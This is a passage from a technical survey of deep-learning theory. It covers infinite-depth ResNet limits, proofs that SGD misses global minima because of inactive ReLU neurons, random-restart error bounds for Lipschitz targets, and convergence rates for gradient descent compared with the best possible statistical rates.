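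The form of the limit depends on the initial weights. If neighbouring layers start with similar weights, the limit is a neural ODE, in which the weights vary smoothly with $s$. *Neural ODEs as the Deep Limit of ResNets with constant weights* (Avelin and Nyström, 2019) proves that SGD on a ResNet converges to SGD on a neural ODE when all layers share one weight matrix.

Independent random weights lead to a different limit, because many consecutive layers change the signal only slightly and their random contributions average out:

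$$\frac{dh}{ds}=\int F(h,w)\,\rho(w,s)\,dw .$$

Here $\rho(\cdot,s)$ is the distribution of the weights near depth $s$, and training changes this distribution. This model is a deep version of the mean-field limit for wide networks.

Lu, Ma and colleagues (2020) show in *A Mean-field Analysis of Deep ResNet and Beyond* that every local minimum of the true risk is global in this limit, for squared loss and noiseless labels. The network's features follow a differential equation that can be run backwards, so different inputs keep different features at every depth. For the same reason, a non-zero error at the output leaves a non-zero gradient with respect to the features at every depth. A rich enough set of neurons can approximate any function of the features, including one that moves them against this gradient. Whenever the risk is positive, some change in the distribution of the weights therefore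 lowers it.

This describes the landscape, not the outcome of training. Lu, Ma and colleagues also show that, under further conditions on the blocks, the risk is minimal if the gradient flow stops at a distribution that covers all possible weights. Ding and colleagues proved that the limit is accurate and that its gradient flow reaches a global minimum, in *Overparameterization of deep ResNet* (2021) and, for more general blocks, in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for multi-layer ResNets* (2021). But in *Understanding the training of infinitely deep and wide ResNets*, Barboni, Peyré and Vialard (2024) point out that such results assume the weights converge, and prove only that the weights they converge to are optimal. They consider the assumption hard to justify, because gradient flow is known to diverge for some simple architectures. Their own theorem proves convergence, but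 only if the initial loss is small enough.

Marion and colleagues link the two questions in *Implicit regularization of deep residual networks towards neural ODEs* (2023). They show that if the initial weights vary smoothly with depth, the trained ResNet stays close to a neural ODE, uniformly over layers and inputs. To extend this result to unlimited training time, they need a lower bound on the gradient like the one in the proofs for wide networks. They obtain it for blocks with a hidden width of order $n$, and it also implies convergence to a global minimum. Their theorem therefore still relies on width to fit the data, and depth only makes the neural ODE a more accurate approximation of the network.

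Chizat (2025), in *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets*, gives the clearest sense in which depth can replace width. Let each block have $m$ hidden units and scale its output by $1/(Lm)$. With independent random initial weights, the network's distance from its infinitely deep limit after a fixed number of gradient steps is at most of order

$$\frac1L+\frac1{\sqrt{Lm}} .$$

The first term is the error of Euler's method, and the second is the sampling error from replacing an average over infinitely many units with one over $Lm$ units. In Ding and colleagues' bound, the sampling error is $1/\sqrt m$, so every block must be wide. In Chizat's bound, it depends only on the product $Lm$, so 100 blocks of one unit have the same sampling error as 10 blocks of ten. Even with $m=1$, a deep enough network behaves as if it were infinitely wide. Chizat confirmed both terms in experiments with tanh units and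 ten training examples, after 100 steps, when the loss was already close to zero.

Multiplying the blocks' outputs by a further factor $\alpha$, with $\alpha$ large but well below $\sqrt{Lm}$, makes the weights move by only about $1/\alpha$ during training. Each block is then nearly linear in its weights, although the whole network is not.

Depth cannot replace the dimension $D$ of the vector that the network passes from block to block. Chaintron, Chizat and Maass (2026), in *ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes*, let $D$ grow as well and obtain an error of order

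$$\frac1L+\sqrt{\frac{D}{Lm}}+\frac1{\sqrt D},$$

provided that $m$ is at least of order $D$. For a budget of $P$ parameters, the bound is smallest when $D$ is of order $P^{1/3}$ and $Lm$ of order $P^{2/3}$. The error then falls like $P^{-1/6}$, so halving it takes 64 times as many parameters. The constants grow super-exponentially with the number of training steps and examples, so the theorem says little about long training on large data sets. Neither this paper nor Chizat's proves that the loss reaches its minimum.

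| Source | Is the limit accurate? | Global convergence? | Main condition | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2020 | not quantified | no, but every local minimum is global | blocks can approximate any function | smooth |
| Ding and colleagues, 2021 | yes | only if the weights converge | initial weights correlated across depth | smooth |
| Marion and colleagues, 2023 | yes | yes | smooth start, hidden width of order $n$ | smooth |
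| Barboni and colleagues, 2024 | yes | yes | small initial loss | smooth |
| Chizat, 2025 | yes | no | fixed number of steps | smooth |
| Chaintron and colleagues, 2026 | yes | no | fixed number of steps and examples | smooth |

### Depth as a way to separate curves

In plain ReLU networks, depth can help for another reason: it makes the tangent kernel better at telling nearby inputs apart. Take two inputs at a small angle $\theta$ in an infinitely wide network. The angle after $\ell$ layers is about $\theta/(1+\ell\theta/(3\pi))$, by the recursion given earlier. Averaging the backward correlations over the layers as before, the kernel between the two inputs, relative to its diagonal, is about

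$$\frac{(1+u)^4-1}{4u(1+u)^3},\qquad u=\frac{L\theta}{3\pi}.$$

This falls from 1 at $u=0$ towards the limit $\tfrac14$. For an angle of 0.1, it is 0.87 with 10 layers, 0.46 with 100 and 0.27 with 1,000. The width of the kernel's peak is therefore proportional to $1/L$.

Buchanan, Gilboa and Wright (2020) use this effect in *Deep Networks and the Multiple Manifold Problem*. The inputs lie on two curves on the unit sphere, one for each class, and the network has to classify every point on both curves correctly, including points outside the training set. If the curves are a distance $\Delta$ apart, the depth must be well above $1/\Delta$, or the kernel's peak at a point on one curve will spread onto the other. The depth must also be large compared with the curvature $\kappa$, so that each curve is nearly straight across the width of a peak. Gradient descent can then fit smooth functions along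 each curve almost independently of the other.

They prove that full-batch gradient descent from a random start succeeds with high probability for a simple pair of curves, if the depth $L$ is large enough for the curves' geometry and both the width and the number of examples are large enough powers of $L$. *Deep Networks Provably Classify Data on Curves* (Wang, Buchanan and colleagues, 2021) extends the theorem to general smooth curves, for which the required depth also depends on the curves' length and on how often they loop back close to themselves.

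Width serves a separate purpose in these theorems, which is to keep the random kernel close to its infinite-width limit. At initialisation, a width proportional to $L$ is enough, up to logarithms and factors that depend on the dimension of the data, but the proof for training needs a much higher power of $L$. When the curves are closer together, the network must be deeper, and every layer must therefore also be wider.

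## Why can SGD miss the best weights even in a wide network?

If a ReLU network has more training data than it can fit exactly and its first hidden layer is wide, SGD almost certainly never reaches the network's lowest possible training loss. A few neurons in that layer start out inactive and stay inactive, and the network could always use them to fit the data a little better. The convergence theorems for wide networks don't cover this case because they assume that the network can fit the data exactly. The loss that SGD reaches may still be very close to the lowest possible.

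### The theorem

Do, Hannibal and Jentzen proved this in *Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning*, which they posted in 2024 and revised in 2025. They consider a sequence of networks with more and more parameters, trained with squared loss on distinct inputs from a bounded cube. Either the depth $L$ or the width $m_1$ of the first hidden layer has to grow, so the theorem excludes sequences of bounded depth in which only the later layers get wider. The main assumption is that the network cannot fit the data, even in the limit:

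$$\mathbb P\Big(\inf_\theta\widehat R(\theta)>0\Big)\to1 .$$

The conclusion is

$$\mathbb P\Big(\inf_t\widehat R(\theta_t)>\inf_\theta\widehat R(\theta)\Big)\to1 ,$$

where $t$ runs over all training steps. With probability tending to one, there is therefore a gap between the infimum and every loss that training ever reaches, however long it runs.

If the infimum is positive with probability one, the chance that training closes this gap is at most

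$$\min\Big\{C\,e^{-\rho m_1},\ \big(1-p^{m(m+1)}\big)^{L-1}\Big\}.$$

Here $p$ is the chance that an initial parameter is negative, $m$ is the largest width, and $C$ and $\rho$ are constants that the theorem does not specify. The expression with $L$ comes from inactive layers, as in the theorem of Cheridito and colleagues. The expression with $m_1$ comes from individual inactive neurons, and it makes failure almost certain even in a shallow network.

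The theorem holds for any minibatches and any step sizes, including negative ones. It also covers many variants of SGD, such as Adam, RMSprop and SGD with momentum, because the proof only requires that the optimiser leave a parameter unchanged as long as every gradient it has received so far is zero.

The theorem doesn't cover AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, because AdamW shrinks parameters even when their gradients are zero. AdamW probably still does no better. If the decay multiplies a neuron's weights and bias by the same positive factor, the neuron's input keeps its sign, so an inactive neuron stays inactive.

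### How many neurons start inactive?

A neuron in the first hidden layer with weights $w$ and bias $b$ is off on the whole cube $[-1,1]^d$ if

$$b<-\big(|w_1|+\dots+|w_d|\big).$$

It then receives no gradient, and no change elsewhere in the network can switch it back on, because its inputs are the data.

With independent random parameters, each neuron has the same positive chance of starting in this state, whatever the width. The number of inactive neurons therefore grows in proportion to $m_1$ on average, and the chance of having fewer than three decays exponentially. How wide the layer must be depends strongly on the input dimension. If all parameters are standard Gaussians, the numbers are:

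| Input dimension $d$ | Chance that a neuron starts inactive | Width for a 99% chance of at least three inactive neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 31 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 75 |
| 5 | 0.0047 | about 1,800 |
| 10 | $6.4\times10^{-6}$ | about 1.3 million |

These widths are for neurons that are inactive on the whole cube. If all minibatches come from a fixed training set, a neuron that is inactive on the set's $n$ inputs is also stuck, so a narrower layer may be enough to contain a stuck neuron.

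Restarts help much less here than they do against inactive layers. With one-dimensional inputs and 50 neurons, a random start has fewer than three inactive neurons with probability $9\times10^{-5}$. It therefore takes about 8,000 restarts to have an even chance of getting one such start, and SGD might still fail from there for other reasons.

The theorem requires the first-layer biases to have at least roughly the same scale as the weights, which excludes He initialisation with zero biases. A neuron without a bias cannot be inactive on an entire cube centred at the origin, because reversing the sign of an input reverses the sign of $w^\top x$.

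### What three spare neurons could do

Three neurons are enough to change a network's prediction on one training example and no other. Take an example $x_k$ and choose a direction $w$ in which no other input has the same projection as $x_k$. Almost every direction works, since the inputs are distinct. Put $u(x)=w^\top(x-x_k)$ and choose $\varepsilon$ smaller than $|u(x_i)|$ for every other example. One suitable combination is

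$$\frac1\varepsilon\Big[\sigma(u+\varepsilon)-2\sigma(u)+\sigma(u-\varepsilon)\Big],$$

which equals 1 at $x_k$ and 0 at all other training inputs.

In a network with one hidden layer, suppose three neurons are inactive and the training loss is $\widehat R(\theta)$. Some example has a squared error of at least $\widehat R(\theta)$, because the loss is an average. Using the three neurons to correct this example lowers the loss by at least $\widehat R(\theta)/n$, so

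$$\inf\widehat R\ \le\ \Big(1-\frac1n\Big)\widehat R(\theta).$$

The inequality therefore prevents a network with three inactive neurons from coming arbitrarily close to the infimum when the infimum is positive, but not when it is zero.

In a deeper network, the three neurons feed into the second hidden layer instead of the output. They can still shift the second layer's inputs for $x_k$ to any values without affecting the other examples. The proof moves these inputs along a straight line between the second layer's inputs for two other examples, one with a lower prediction and one with a higher one. The output for $x_k$ changes continuously along this line, so by the intermediate value theorem it takes every value between the two predictions.

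The spare neurons can therefore move the prediction for $x_k$ to any value strictly between the lowest and highest predictions on the training set. This at least partly corrects most kinds of error, but it does not help when the highest prediction is too low or the lowest is too high. If these are the only errors, the proof uses a separate geometric argument.

### Why the wide-network theorems still hold

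The theorem cannot apply to a fixed data set as the first layer grows without limit. Once that layer's width $m_1$ reaches the number of examples $n$, the network can interpolate the labels, and the infimum of the training loss is zero. So $n$ must grow fast enough to stay above $m_1$.

The infimum of the training loss is positive with probability one if there are fewer parameters than examples, $P<n$, and the labels have continuous random noise. The network's possible predictions on the $n$ inputs form a set of dimension at most $P$ in an $n$-dimensional space, and the noisy labels lie in this set or on its boundary with probability zero.

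The wide-network proofs for squared loss require $P\ge n$ and show that the training loss tends to zero, so no network and data set can satisfy both sets of assumptions.

| | Wide-network theorems, squared loss | 2024 non-convergence theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible training loss | zero | positive |
| Size of the network | large enough to interpolate, usually by a wide margin | too small to interpolate, but with a wide first layer or great depth |
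| Inputs | distinct, usually at least $\phi$ apart | distinct |
| Initial biases | usually none | similar in scale to the weights, or larger |
| Step sizes | small | any |
| Result, with high probability | the loss tends to its infimum | the loss stays above its infimum |

A very wide network may also have thousands of inactive neurons, but they do no harm because the active neurons can fit every example without them.

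Neither side covers a network that is large enough to fit its data but narrower than the convergence theorems require. For one hidden layer and a standard random start, Nguyen's theorem requires a width of about $n^2$, while $n$ neurons are enough to fit the data.

### Failure on new data

The 2024 theorem concerns the training loss. Do, Jentzen and Riekert (2025), in *Non-convergence to the optimal risk for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization*, prove a similar result for the true risk. It applies to every fully connected network with at least one hidden layer, whatever its width and depth, and to any bounded inputs. The target $f^*$ only has to be non-constant. With positive probability, the true risk then stays above the lowest value that the architecture allows:

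$$\mathbb P\Big(\inf_t R(\theta_t)>\inf_\theta R(\theta)\Big)>0 .$$

The true risk therefore does not converge in probability to its optimum. The theorem covers ReLU and any other non-constant activation that is flat on some interval, provided it is smooth enough. It also covers slightly more optimisers than the 2024 theorem, including Adadelta.

In this proof, SGD fails when an entire layer is inactive, which makes the network's output constant. The proof shows that some non-constant network always does better, unless the target is constant.

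Do and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not show how large the probability of failure is. It can be extremely small. With one hidden layer, inputs from $[-1,1]$ and standard Gaussian parameters, all $m$ neurons start inactive with probability $4^{-m}$, which is about one in a million for 10 neurons and $6\times10^{-61}$ for 100. Failures this rare are compatible with the wide-network theorems, which guarantee success only with high probability, such as $1-O(1/n)$.

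Do and colleagues show that the probability of SGD missing the best weights tends to one for networks that are very deep relative to their width. In wide, shallow networks, SGD can also miss the weights that minimize the true risk with high probability. According to the literature review in *Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning*, an earlier paper by the same group proved this for one hidden layer, under conditions on the target and the input distribution that ensure a best set of weights exists.

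### How much is lost?

Missing the infimum may cost very little. For one hidden layer, the three-neuron construction gives a lower bound on the loss of accuracy. If $3q$ neurons are inactive, they could correct the $q$ examples with the largest errors, so

$$\widehat R(\theta)\ \ge\ \frac{n}{n-q}\,\inf\widehat R .$$

With one-dimensional inputs, 10,000 noisy examples and 1,000 neurons, about 250 of which start inactive, $q=83$ and the training loss must end up at least 0.8% above its infimum. The actual gap may be larger, since the bound uses each group of three neurons to correct only one example. But some of the missed improvement would have come from fitting noise in the labels, which does not help on new data.

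Inactive neurons reduce the network's effective width. For a smooth curved target on an interval, the lowest squared error that $m$ neurons can achieve falls like $1/m^4$. Losing a quarter of the neurons multiplies this error by about 3.2, but the error still tends to zero as the network grows. These calculations don't establish whether SGD finds good weights for the neurons that remain active.

Do, Hannibal and Jentzen stress that their theorem does not mean SGD fails to train networks. It does imply that when the network cannot fit the data exactly, any success must come from reaching losses close to the infimum but strictly above it.

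### Good critical points that are not optimal

Ibragimov, Jentzen and Riekert (2022), in *Convergence to good non-optimal critical points in the training of neural networks*, prove that training can miss the best parameters in a very simple setting. The network has one input and one hidden layer. Its weights are random positive numbers that stay fixed, and gradient flow on the true risk trains only the biases of the hidden neurons. The risk still has many bad local minima.

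Their ReLU theorem assumes a target that is twice continuously differentiable, piecewise polynomial, increasing and strictly convex on the interval of inputs, and zero at its left end. There is no separate Lipschitz assumption, but continuous piecewise polynomials are automatically Lipschitz on a bounded interval. For some constants $c,\kappa>0$, the risk satisfies

$$R(\theta(s))\ \le\ c\,m^{-\kappa}+\frac{C_m}{s}\qquad\text{for all times }s>0$$

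with probability at least $1-c\,m^{-\kappa}$ over a single random start. Here $C_m$ is random and may depend on the width. The bound on the final risk does not reach zero at any fixed width, but it tends to zero as the network gets wider. The theorem does not give a value for $\kappa$.

The condition for a critical point shows why its risk can be small. Neuron $j$ contributes a kink at $\xi_j=-b_j/w_j$, and training its bias moves this kink along the interval. At a critical point, each neuron with a kink inside the interval satisfies

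$$\mathbb E\big[(f_\theta(X)-f^*(X))\,\mathbf 1\{X>\xi_j\}\big]=0 .$$

Subtracting this equation at one kink from the same equation at the next shows that the average error between the two kinks is zero. The network's graph must therefore meet the target's graph between every two neighbouring kinks. If there are many kinks in different places and each changes the slope only slightly, the two graphs stay close everywhere. The proof also shows that gradient flow avoids certain bad saddle points with probability one.

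Most of the neurons in this theorem contribute almost nothing after training. Each initial weight is of order $m^{-\beta}$ with $\beta<\tfrac13$, so one neuron changes the slope by about $m^{-2\beta}$, and all $m$ neurons together change it by about $m^{1-2\beta}$. This total grows without bound as $m$ grows, but the slope of the target is fixed. To fit the target, training has to push most of the kinks to the right end of the interval or beyond, where the neurons are inactive. The risk still tends to zero with width because enough neurons remain active.

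Ibragimov and colleagues also prove a version for the clipping activation $\min\{\max\{z,0\},1\}$. In this version, the output bias is also trained, and the target must be continuous, piecewise polynomial and strictly increasing, but need not be convex. They report that Gentile and Welper independently obtained a related result for ReLU, with all hidden weights equal to 1, output weights of $\pm1$ and uniformly distributed inputs. That result gives exponentially fast convergence and does not require an increasing target.

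None of these theorems covers SGD on a finite data set. Ibragimov and colleagues expect that their proof can be extended to this case, but they think training the weights as well would be extremely hard to analyse. Their evidence for trainable weights comes from simulations of SGD and Adam on ReLU networks with one to three hidden layers. Training appeared to end at critical points that were not global minima but had a risk very close to the optimum. Ibragimov and colleagues conjecture that this is also why gradient methods succeed on ordinary networks.

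## What is proven for Lipschitz target functions?

For every Lipschitz target, some procedure that trains deep ReLU networks by SGD provably brings the error on new data to zero as the networks, the data and the number of restarts grow. The proof uses only the random starting weights, so it would also work without training. Theorems that do rely on gradient descent give convergence rates close to the best possible for deep networks with a smooth activation, and slower rates for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, but they require networks of impractical size.

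### The restart bound

Jentzen and Welti take inputs from $[0,1]^d$, labels from $[0,1]$ and a target with Lipschitz constant $\Lambda$. SGD runs from $N$ independent starts, each uniform on the cube $[-c,c]^P$ with $c\ge\max\{2,\Lambda\}$. A separate set of $M$ examples then serves to compare the weights that the runs have visited. The procedure discards any weights outside the cube and returns those with the lowest empirical risk on the $M$ examples. For $L$ hidden layers of $m\ge d$ neurons, the expected error $\mathbb E|f_{\hat\theta}(X)-f^*(X)|$ is at most

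$$\frac{dc^3}{\min\{L+1,m\}^{1/d}}+\frac{c^3(L+1)(m+1)\ln(eM)}{M^{1/4}}+\frac{(L+1)(m+1)^{L+1}c^{L+2}}{N^{1/(2(L+1)(m+1)^2)}} .$$

The terms bound the square roots of the approximation, generalisation and optimisation errors defined at the start, which together bound the squared error.

*Approximation.* A Lipschitz function is determined up to a small error by its values on a fine grid of points $z_1,\dots,z_k$. The function

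$$F(x)=\max_i\big(f^*(z_i)-\Lambda\|x-z_i\|_1\big)$$

never exceeds $f^*$, and it falls short by at most $2\Lambda$ times the distance from $x$ to the nearest grid point. With $k$ points in $d$ dimensions, that distance is of order $k^{-1/d}$. A ReLU network can compute $F$ exactly, because $|z|=\sigma(z)+\sigma(-z)$ and $\max(a,b)=a+\sigma(b-a)$.

Comparing the $k$ numbers one after another takes about $k$ layers, which is why the bound contains the smaller of depth and width. Jentzen and Riekert (2020), in *Strong overall error analysis for the training of artificial neural networks*, compare them in pairs, then compare the winners, and so on, which takes only about $\log_2k$ layers. Their approximation term is

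$$\frac{6dc}{\min\{2^{L+1},m\}^{1/d}},$$

so the depth only has to grow like the logarithm of the width.

*Generalisation.* An average over $M$ examples typically differs from its expected value by an amount of order $M^{-1/2}$, and taking the square root gives $M^{-1/4}$. The exponent does not depend on the input dimension.

*Optimisation.* Let $\vartheta$ be weights in the cube for which the network approximates the target well. A random start lies within $\delta$ of $\vartheta$ in every coordinate with probability at least $(\delta/2c)^P$, so the nearest of $N$ starts is typically at most about $2cN^{-1/P}$ away. The optimisation error is at most this distance times a bound on how steeply the empirical risk can change. Jentzen and Welti replace the number of parameters $P$ with the larger but simpler $(L+1)(m+1)^2$.

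### A random search in place of training

The optimisation error is bounded without using any property of the gradient. Since the starting weights are among the candidates, the best candidate has an empirical risk no higher than that of the best starting weights, whatever SGD does afterwards. Jentzen and Welti's theorem even allows arbitrary data for the gradient steps and a negative step size, which would make training increase the loss. Jentzen and Riekert note that their bound is the same if SGD takes no steps at all. They describe the effect of the number of gradient steps as one of the most challenging problems, and leave it open.

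Without gradients, the search is hopelessly slow. Take a network with three affine layers, meaning two hidden layers and an output layer, with width 10 and $c=2$. The optimisation term is then

$$\frac{3\cdot11^3\cdot2^4}{N^{1/726}}=\frac{63{,}888}{N^{1/726}},$$

and bringing it down to 0.1 takes about $10^{4215}$ restarts. Halving it again takes about $10^{219}$ times as many. Part of this comes from the generous estimate of $P$. With one input, the network has 141 parameters, and the same proof with the exact count gives about $10^{1002}$.

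The bound is uninformative for this network even with unlimited restarts. The target and the clipped output both lie in $[0,1]$, so the error cannot exceed 1, but with one input the approximation term alone is $8/3$, or 1.5 in Jentzen and Riekert's version. Reducing that term to 0.1 takes 80 affine layers of width 80 in the original bound, and the optimisation term then requires about $10^{189{,}000{,}000}$ restarts. In Jentzen and Riekert's version, seven affine layers of width 120 are enough, and the number of restarts falls to about $10^{3{,}900{,}000}$.

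Jentzen and Welti consider their rate far from optimal. To their knowledge, they were the first to bound all three errors together for SGD with random initialisation. They prove that the procedure works in the limit, but their result gives no reason to expect success with the few restarts that are feasible in practice.

### The order of limits

The positive half of the theorem by Cheridito and colleagues follows from this bound. With the error capped at 1 and $T$ for the number of gradient steps, it can be written as

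$$\lim_{\min\{L,m\}\to\infty}\ \lim_{\min\{M,N\}\to\infty}\ \sup_{T\ge0}\ \mathbb E\Big[\min\big\{\mathbb E_X|f_{\hat\theta}(X)-f^*(X)|,\,1\big\}\Big]=0 .$$

The inner limit removes the generalisation and optimisation terms for each fixed architecture, and the outer limit then removes the approximation term. The supremum over $T$ includes $T=0$, so this statement also holds without training.

The order matters because a larger network makes both of the other terms worse. One can let everything grow together, but only if the data and the restarts keep ahead of the network. By the formula above, $M$ has to grow faster than $(Lm)^4$, up to logarithms, which is a polynomial requirement. The number of restarts has to grow faster than

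$$\exp\big(2L^2m^2\log m\big).$$

If the number of restarts stays fixed instead, the bound becomes useless as the network grows, and inactive layers keep the actual error high in networks much deeper than they are wide.

### The best possible rate

To judge a rate, one needs to know what any method could achieve with $n$ noisy examples. A simple method is to divide the cube into cells of side $h$ and predict the average label in each cell. The target varies by an amount of order $h$ within a cell, which contributes $h^2$ to the squared error. A cell contains about $nh^d$ examples, so the noise contributes about $1/(nh^d)$. The two are equal when $h=n^{-1/(2+d)}$, and the squared error is then of order

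$$n^{-2/(2+d)} .$$

No method can improve on this rate for all Lipschitz targets. The rate is slow in high dimensions. Halving the error takes four times as much data when $d=2$ and 64 times as much when $d=10$.

The same reasoning applies to Hölder targets, which satisfy $|f^*(x)-f^*(x')|\le C\|x-x'\|^p$ for some $p$ between 0 and 1. For example, the square root on $[0,1]$ is Hölder with $p=\tfrac12$. Kohler, Krzyżak and Molinero Römer (2026), in *Estimation of a regression function from dependent data*, quote the best possible rate, $n^{-2p/(2p+d)}$, from a 1982 paper by Stone. The formula also holds for smoother targets, where $p$ is the number of derivatives.

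The restart bound falls far short of this benchmark even with unlimited restarts. In Jentzen and Riekert's version, choosing the width to balance the first two terms gives a squared error of order $n^{-1/(2d+2)}$, up to logarithms. At this rate, halving the squared error for $d=10$ takes about four million times as much data.

### Gradient descent on shallow ReLU networks

Kuzborskij and Szepesvári (2022), in *Learning Lipschitz Functions by GD-trained Shallow Overparameterized ReLU Neural Networks*, analyse full-batch gradient descent on the hidden weights of a network with one hidden layer. The inputs lie on the unit sphere in $\mathbb R^d$ with $d>2$, and the labels contain bounded noise. The neurons start in pairs whose outputs cancel, as in the construction of Bombari and colleagues, so the network initially outputs zero.

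Training has to stop early. Kuzborskij and Szepesvári cite a result by Kohler and Krzyżak that if the training loss falls well below $1/n$, then for some noisy distributions the error on new data stays above a positive constant. A guarantee of zero training loss therefore doesn't help for these distributions.

Their proof replaces the network by regression with its tangent kernel. At every input, the squared difference between the two predictions is at most about $(n/d)^4/\sqrt m$. A kernel comes with a space of functions that it can represent, and a norm that measures how rough they are. The Lipschitz target is usually too rough to belong to this space, but the space contains functions close to it:

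1. Some function $h$ with squared norm at most $\rho$ lies within about $\rho^{-1/(d-2)}$ of the target.
2. Gradient descent with a suitable stopping rule learns $h$ with a squared error of about $\rho\,e_n$, where $e_n$ is the rule's error for functions of norm 1.
3. The total, $\rho^{-2/(d-2)}+\rho\,e_n$, is smallest when $\rho=e_n^{-(d-2)/d}$, and is then of order $e_n^{2/d}$.

Kuzborskij and Szepesvári put $e_n=n^{-d/(d+2)}$, which would give the optimal $n^{-2/(2+d)}$. For $d\ge4$, however, this value of $e_n$ is smaller than any method can achieve. The tangent kernel has a kink where its two inputs coincide, and its space consists essentially of functions with $d/2$ derivatives on a sphere of dimension $d-1$. Stone's formula then gives

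$$e_n=n^{-d/(2d-1)},$$

a rate that Kuzborskij and Szepesvári themselves quote from an earlier analysis of gradient descent with a penalty. With this value, their argument yields a squared error of $n^{-2/(2d-1)}$. For $d=10$ the exponent is about 0.11, compared with 0.17 for $n^{-2/(2+d)}$. (The best possible rate on the sphere is slightly faster still, $n^{-2/(1+d)}$, because the sphere has one dimension fewer.) This doesn't show that gradient descent is suboptimal. The loss may come from the stopping rule, which suits functions much smoother than the target.

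Omitting biases also limits which targets the network can learn. Since $\sigma(z)-\sigma(-z)=z$, the difference $f_\theta(x)-f_\theta(-x)$ is always linear in $x$, so a network of this kind cannot learn $x_1^3$ on the whole sphere, however wide it is. Appending the same positive coordinate to every input and rescaling the result to length 1 removes this obstacle, because the data then lie in half of the sphere.

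The stopping rule affects the rate. A classical rule, which stops after about $n^{1/3}$ steps, has $e_n=n^{-1/3}$ and gives the rate $n^{-2/(3d)}$. Another rule computes the stopping time from the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix and the noise level. As the noise goes to zero, training runs longer under this rule, until the network interpolates.

The required width contains a polynomial of degree 6 in $n$ and, for the rate that Kuzborskij and Szepesvári state, another of degree 8 in $n/d$. For $n=1{,}000$ and $d=10$, this is about $10^{18}$ neurons, ignoring constants. Kuzborskij and Szepesvári leave open whether much narrower networks can achieve the optimal rate.

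### Deep networks with logistic activation

For smooth activations, the eigenvalues of the tangent kernel decay exponentially. Kuzborskij and Szepesvári note that approximating a Lipschitz function then requires functions of exponentially large norm. They conclude that either gradient descent cannot learn all Lipschitz functions with such activations, or fixed-kernel theory is too weak to show that it can.

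Kohler found a way round this in 2024 for the logistic activation $1/(1+e^{-z})$, by letting the initial weights depend on the amount of data. Kohler and Krzyżak (2025), in *Statistically guided deep learning*, describe the construction. The network is a sum of $Q$ small networks computed in parallel,

$$f_\theta(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{Q}v_j\,g_j(x),$$

and the depth and width of each $g_j$ depend only on $d$ and the smoothness of the target. The output weights $v_j$ start at zero. The inner weights are uniform on a fixed interval, but for a Lipschitz target the weights on the inputs are uniform on an interval whose length grows like $n^{1/(2+d)}\log n$. More data therefore makes the logistic functions steeper, and the kernel is no longer fixed.

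Full-batch gradient descent on all the weights then achieves an expected squared error of order

$$n^{-2/(2+d)+\varepsilon}$$

for any $\varepsilon>0$, which is almost the best possible rate. For Hölder targets, the theorem likewise comes within $\varepsilon$ of Stone's exponent.

The method still relies largely on random search. The number $Q$ of small networks is so large that some start with useful inner weights by chance, and gradient descent in effect selects these by adjusting the output weights. Kohler and colleagues remark that training the inner weights is not important in this line of work. The method improves greatly on restarts because the size of the small networks does not grow with $n$, so a polynomial number of them is enough. The full network can also combine the useful ones, since all of them are available at once.

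Kohler's theorem requires $Q$ to grow faster than $n^{186}$ for a Lipschitz target with $d=1$, and faster than $n^{4678}$ with $d=2$. Kohler and Krzyżak acknowledge that nobody could compute this estimate in practice.

Their own version chooses the step size and the number of steps from the data. It starts from a minimum number of steps and keeps doubling it, with the step size as its reciprocal, until the run satisfies three conditions. The gradients must be small on average, the final loss must not exceed the average loss along the way by more than order $1/n$, and the squared distance travelled must be at most of order $(\log n)/n$. If the input weights start on $[-A,A]$ and the inner weights on $[-B,B]$, the expected squared error is at most a constant times

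$$\mathbb E\Big[\inf_{\|\theta-\theta_0\|\le1/n}\mathbb E_X|f_\theta(X)-f^*(X)|^2\Big]+\frac{A^dB^{(L-1)d}}{n^{1-\varepsilon}} .$$

The first term requires a good approximation of the target to exist within a distance of $1/n$ from the random initial weights, so the weights are supposed to move very little. The second term limits how steep the network may be. With $A$ of order $n^{1/(2+d)}$ and fixed $B$, it is of order $n^{-2/(2+d)+\varepsilon}$, the same rate as before.

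Kohler and Krzyżak also illustrate why the starting weights matter, using 100 simulated examples with one input variable. With a standard initialisation, a logistic network with four hidden layers of 20 neurons, trained by Adam, learned only a constant, with an error of 0.0132. With $A=1{,}000$, $B=20$ and output weights of zero, three networks of similar size followed the target, with errors between 0.0069 and 0.0111. This is a single example, and all of these networks are far smaller than the 2024 theorem requires.

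Kohler and colleagues extended the theorem in 2026 to time series data, provided the dependence between examples fades exponentially with the time between them. They also showed that if the inputs lie on a surface of dimension $d^*$ inside $\mathbb R^d$, the rate for Lipschitz targets becomes $n^{-2/(2+d^*)+\varepsilon}$. For a two-dimensional surface in 100 dimensions, the rate improves from about $n^{-0.02}$ to about $n^{-0.5}$. The required number of small networks still depends on $d$.

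The table compares the rates for Lipschitz targets, ignoring logarithmic factors and the arbitrarily small $\varepsilon$. The last two rows are for full-batch gradient descent, not SGD.

| Result | Network | How the weights are found | Squared error | Extra data to halve the error, $d=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | any | any method | $n^{-2/(2+d)}$ | 64 times |
| Jentzen and Riekert, 2020 | deep ReLU | best of unlimited random starts | $n^{-1/(2d+2)}$ | 4 million times |
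| Kuzborskij and Szepesvári, 2022, with the corrected $e_n$ | ReLU, one hidden layer | gradient descent, stopped early | $n^{-2/(2d-1)}$ for $d\ge4$ | 700 times |
| Kohler and Krzyżak, 2025 | deep logistic | gradient descent from a special start | $n^{-2/(2+d)}$ | 64 times |

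## What do wide networks trained by gradient descent provably learn?

A very wide ReLU network trained by gradient descent or SGD provably learns as well as regression with its tangent kernel, if training stops at the right time. Two papers from 2026 prove this for deep networks, at the best rate that any method can guarantee under standard conditions. But the kernel of a deep ReLU network gives no better rate than that of a shallow one, and regression with it needs a huge number of examples to learn some simple functions accurately, including a single neuron.

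### From training steps to new data

A wide network can fit any labels, so a guarantee on new data has to use the fact that training reaches only some of the possible weight settings. In the kernel regime, these settings are close to the random initialization $\theta_0$, where the network is close to a linear model whose features are the entries of $\nabla f_{\theta_0}(x)$. These features depend on $\theta_0$ but not on training. The distance $\theta$ moves from $\theta_0$ limits how complicated a function the model can produce, however many parameters it has.

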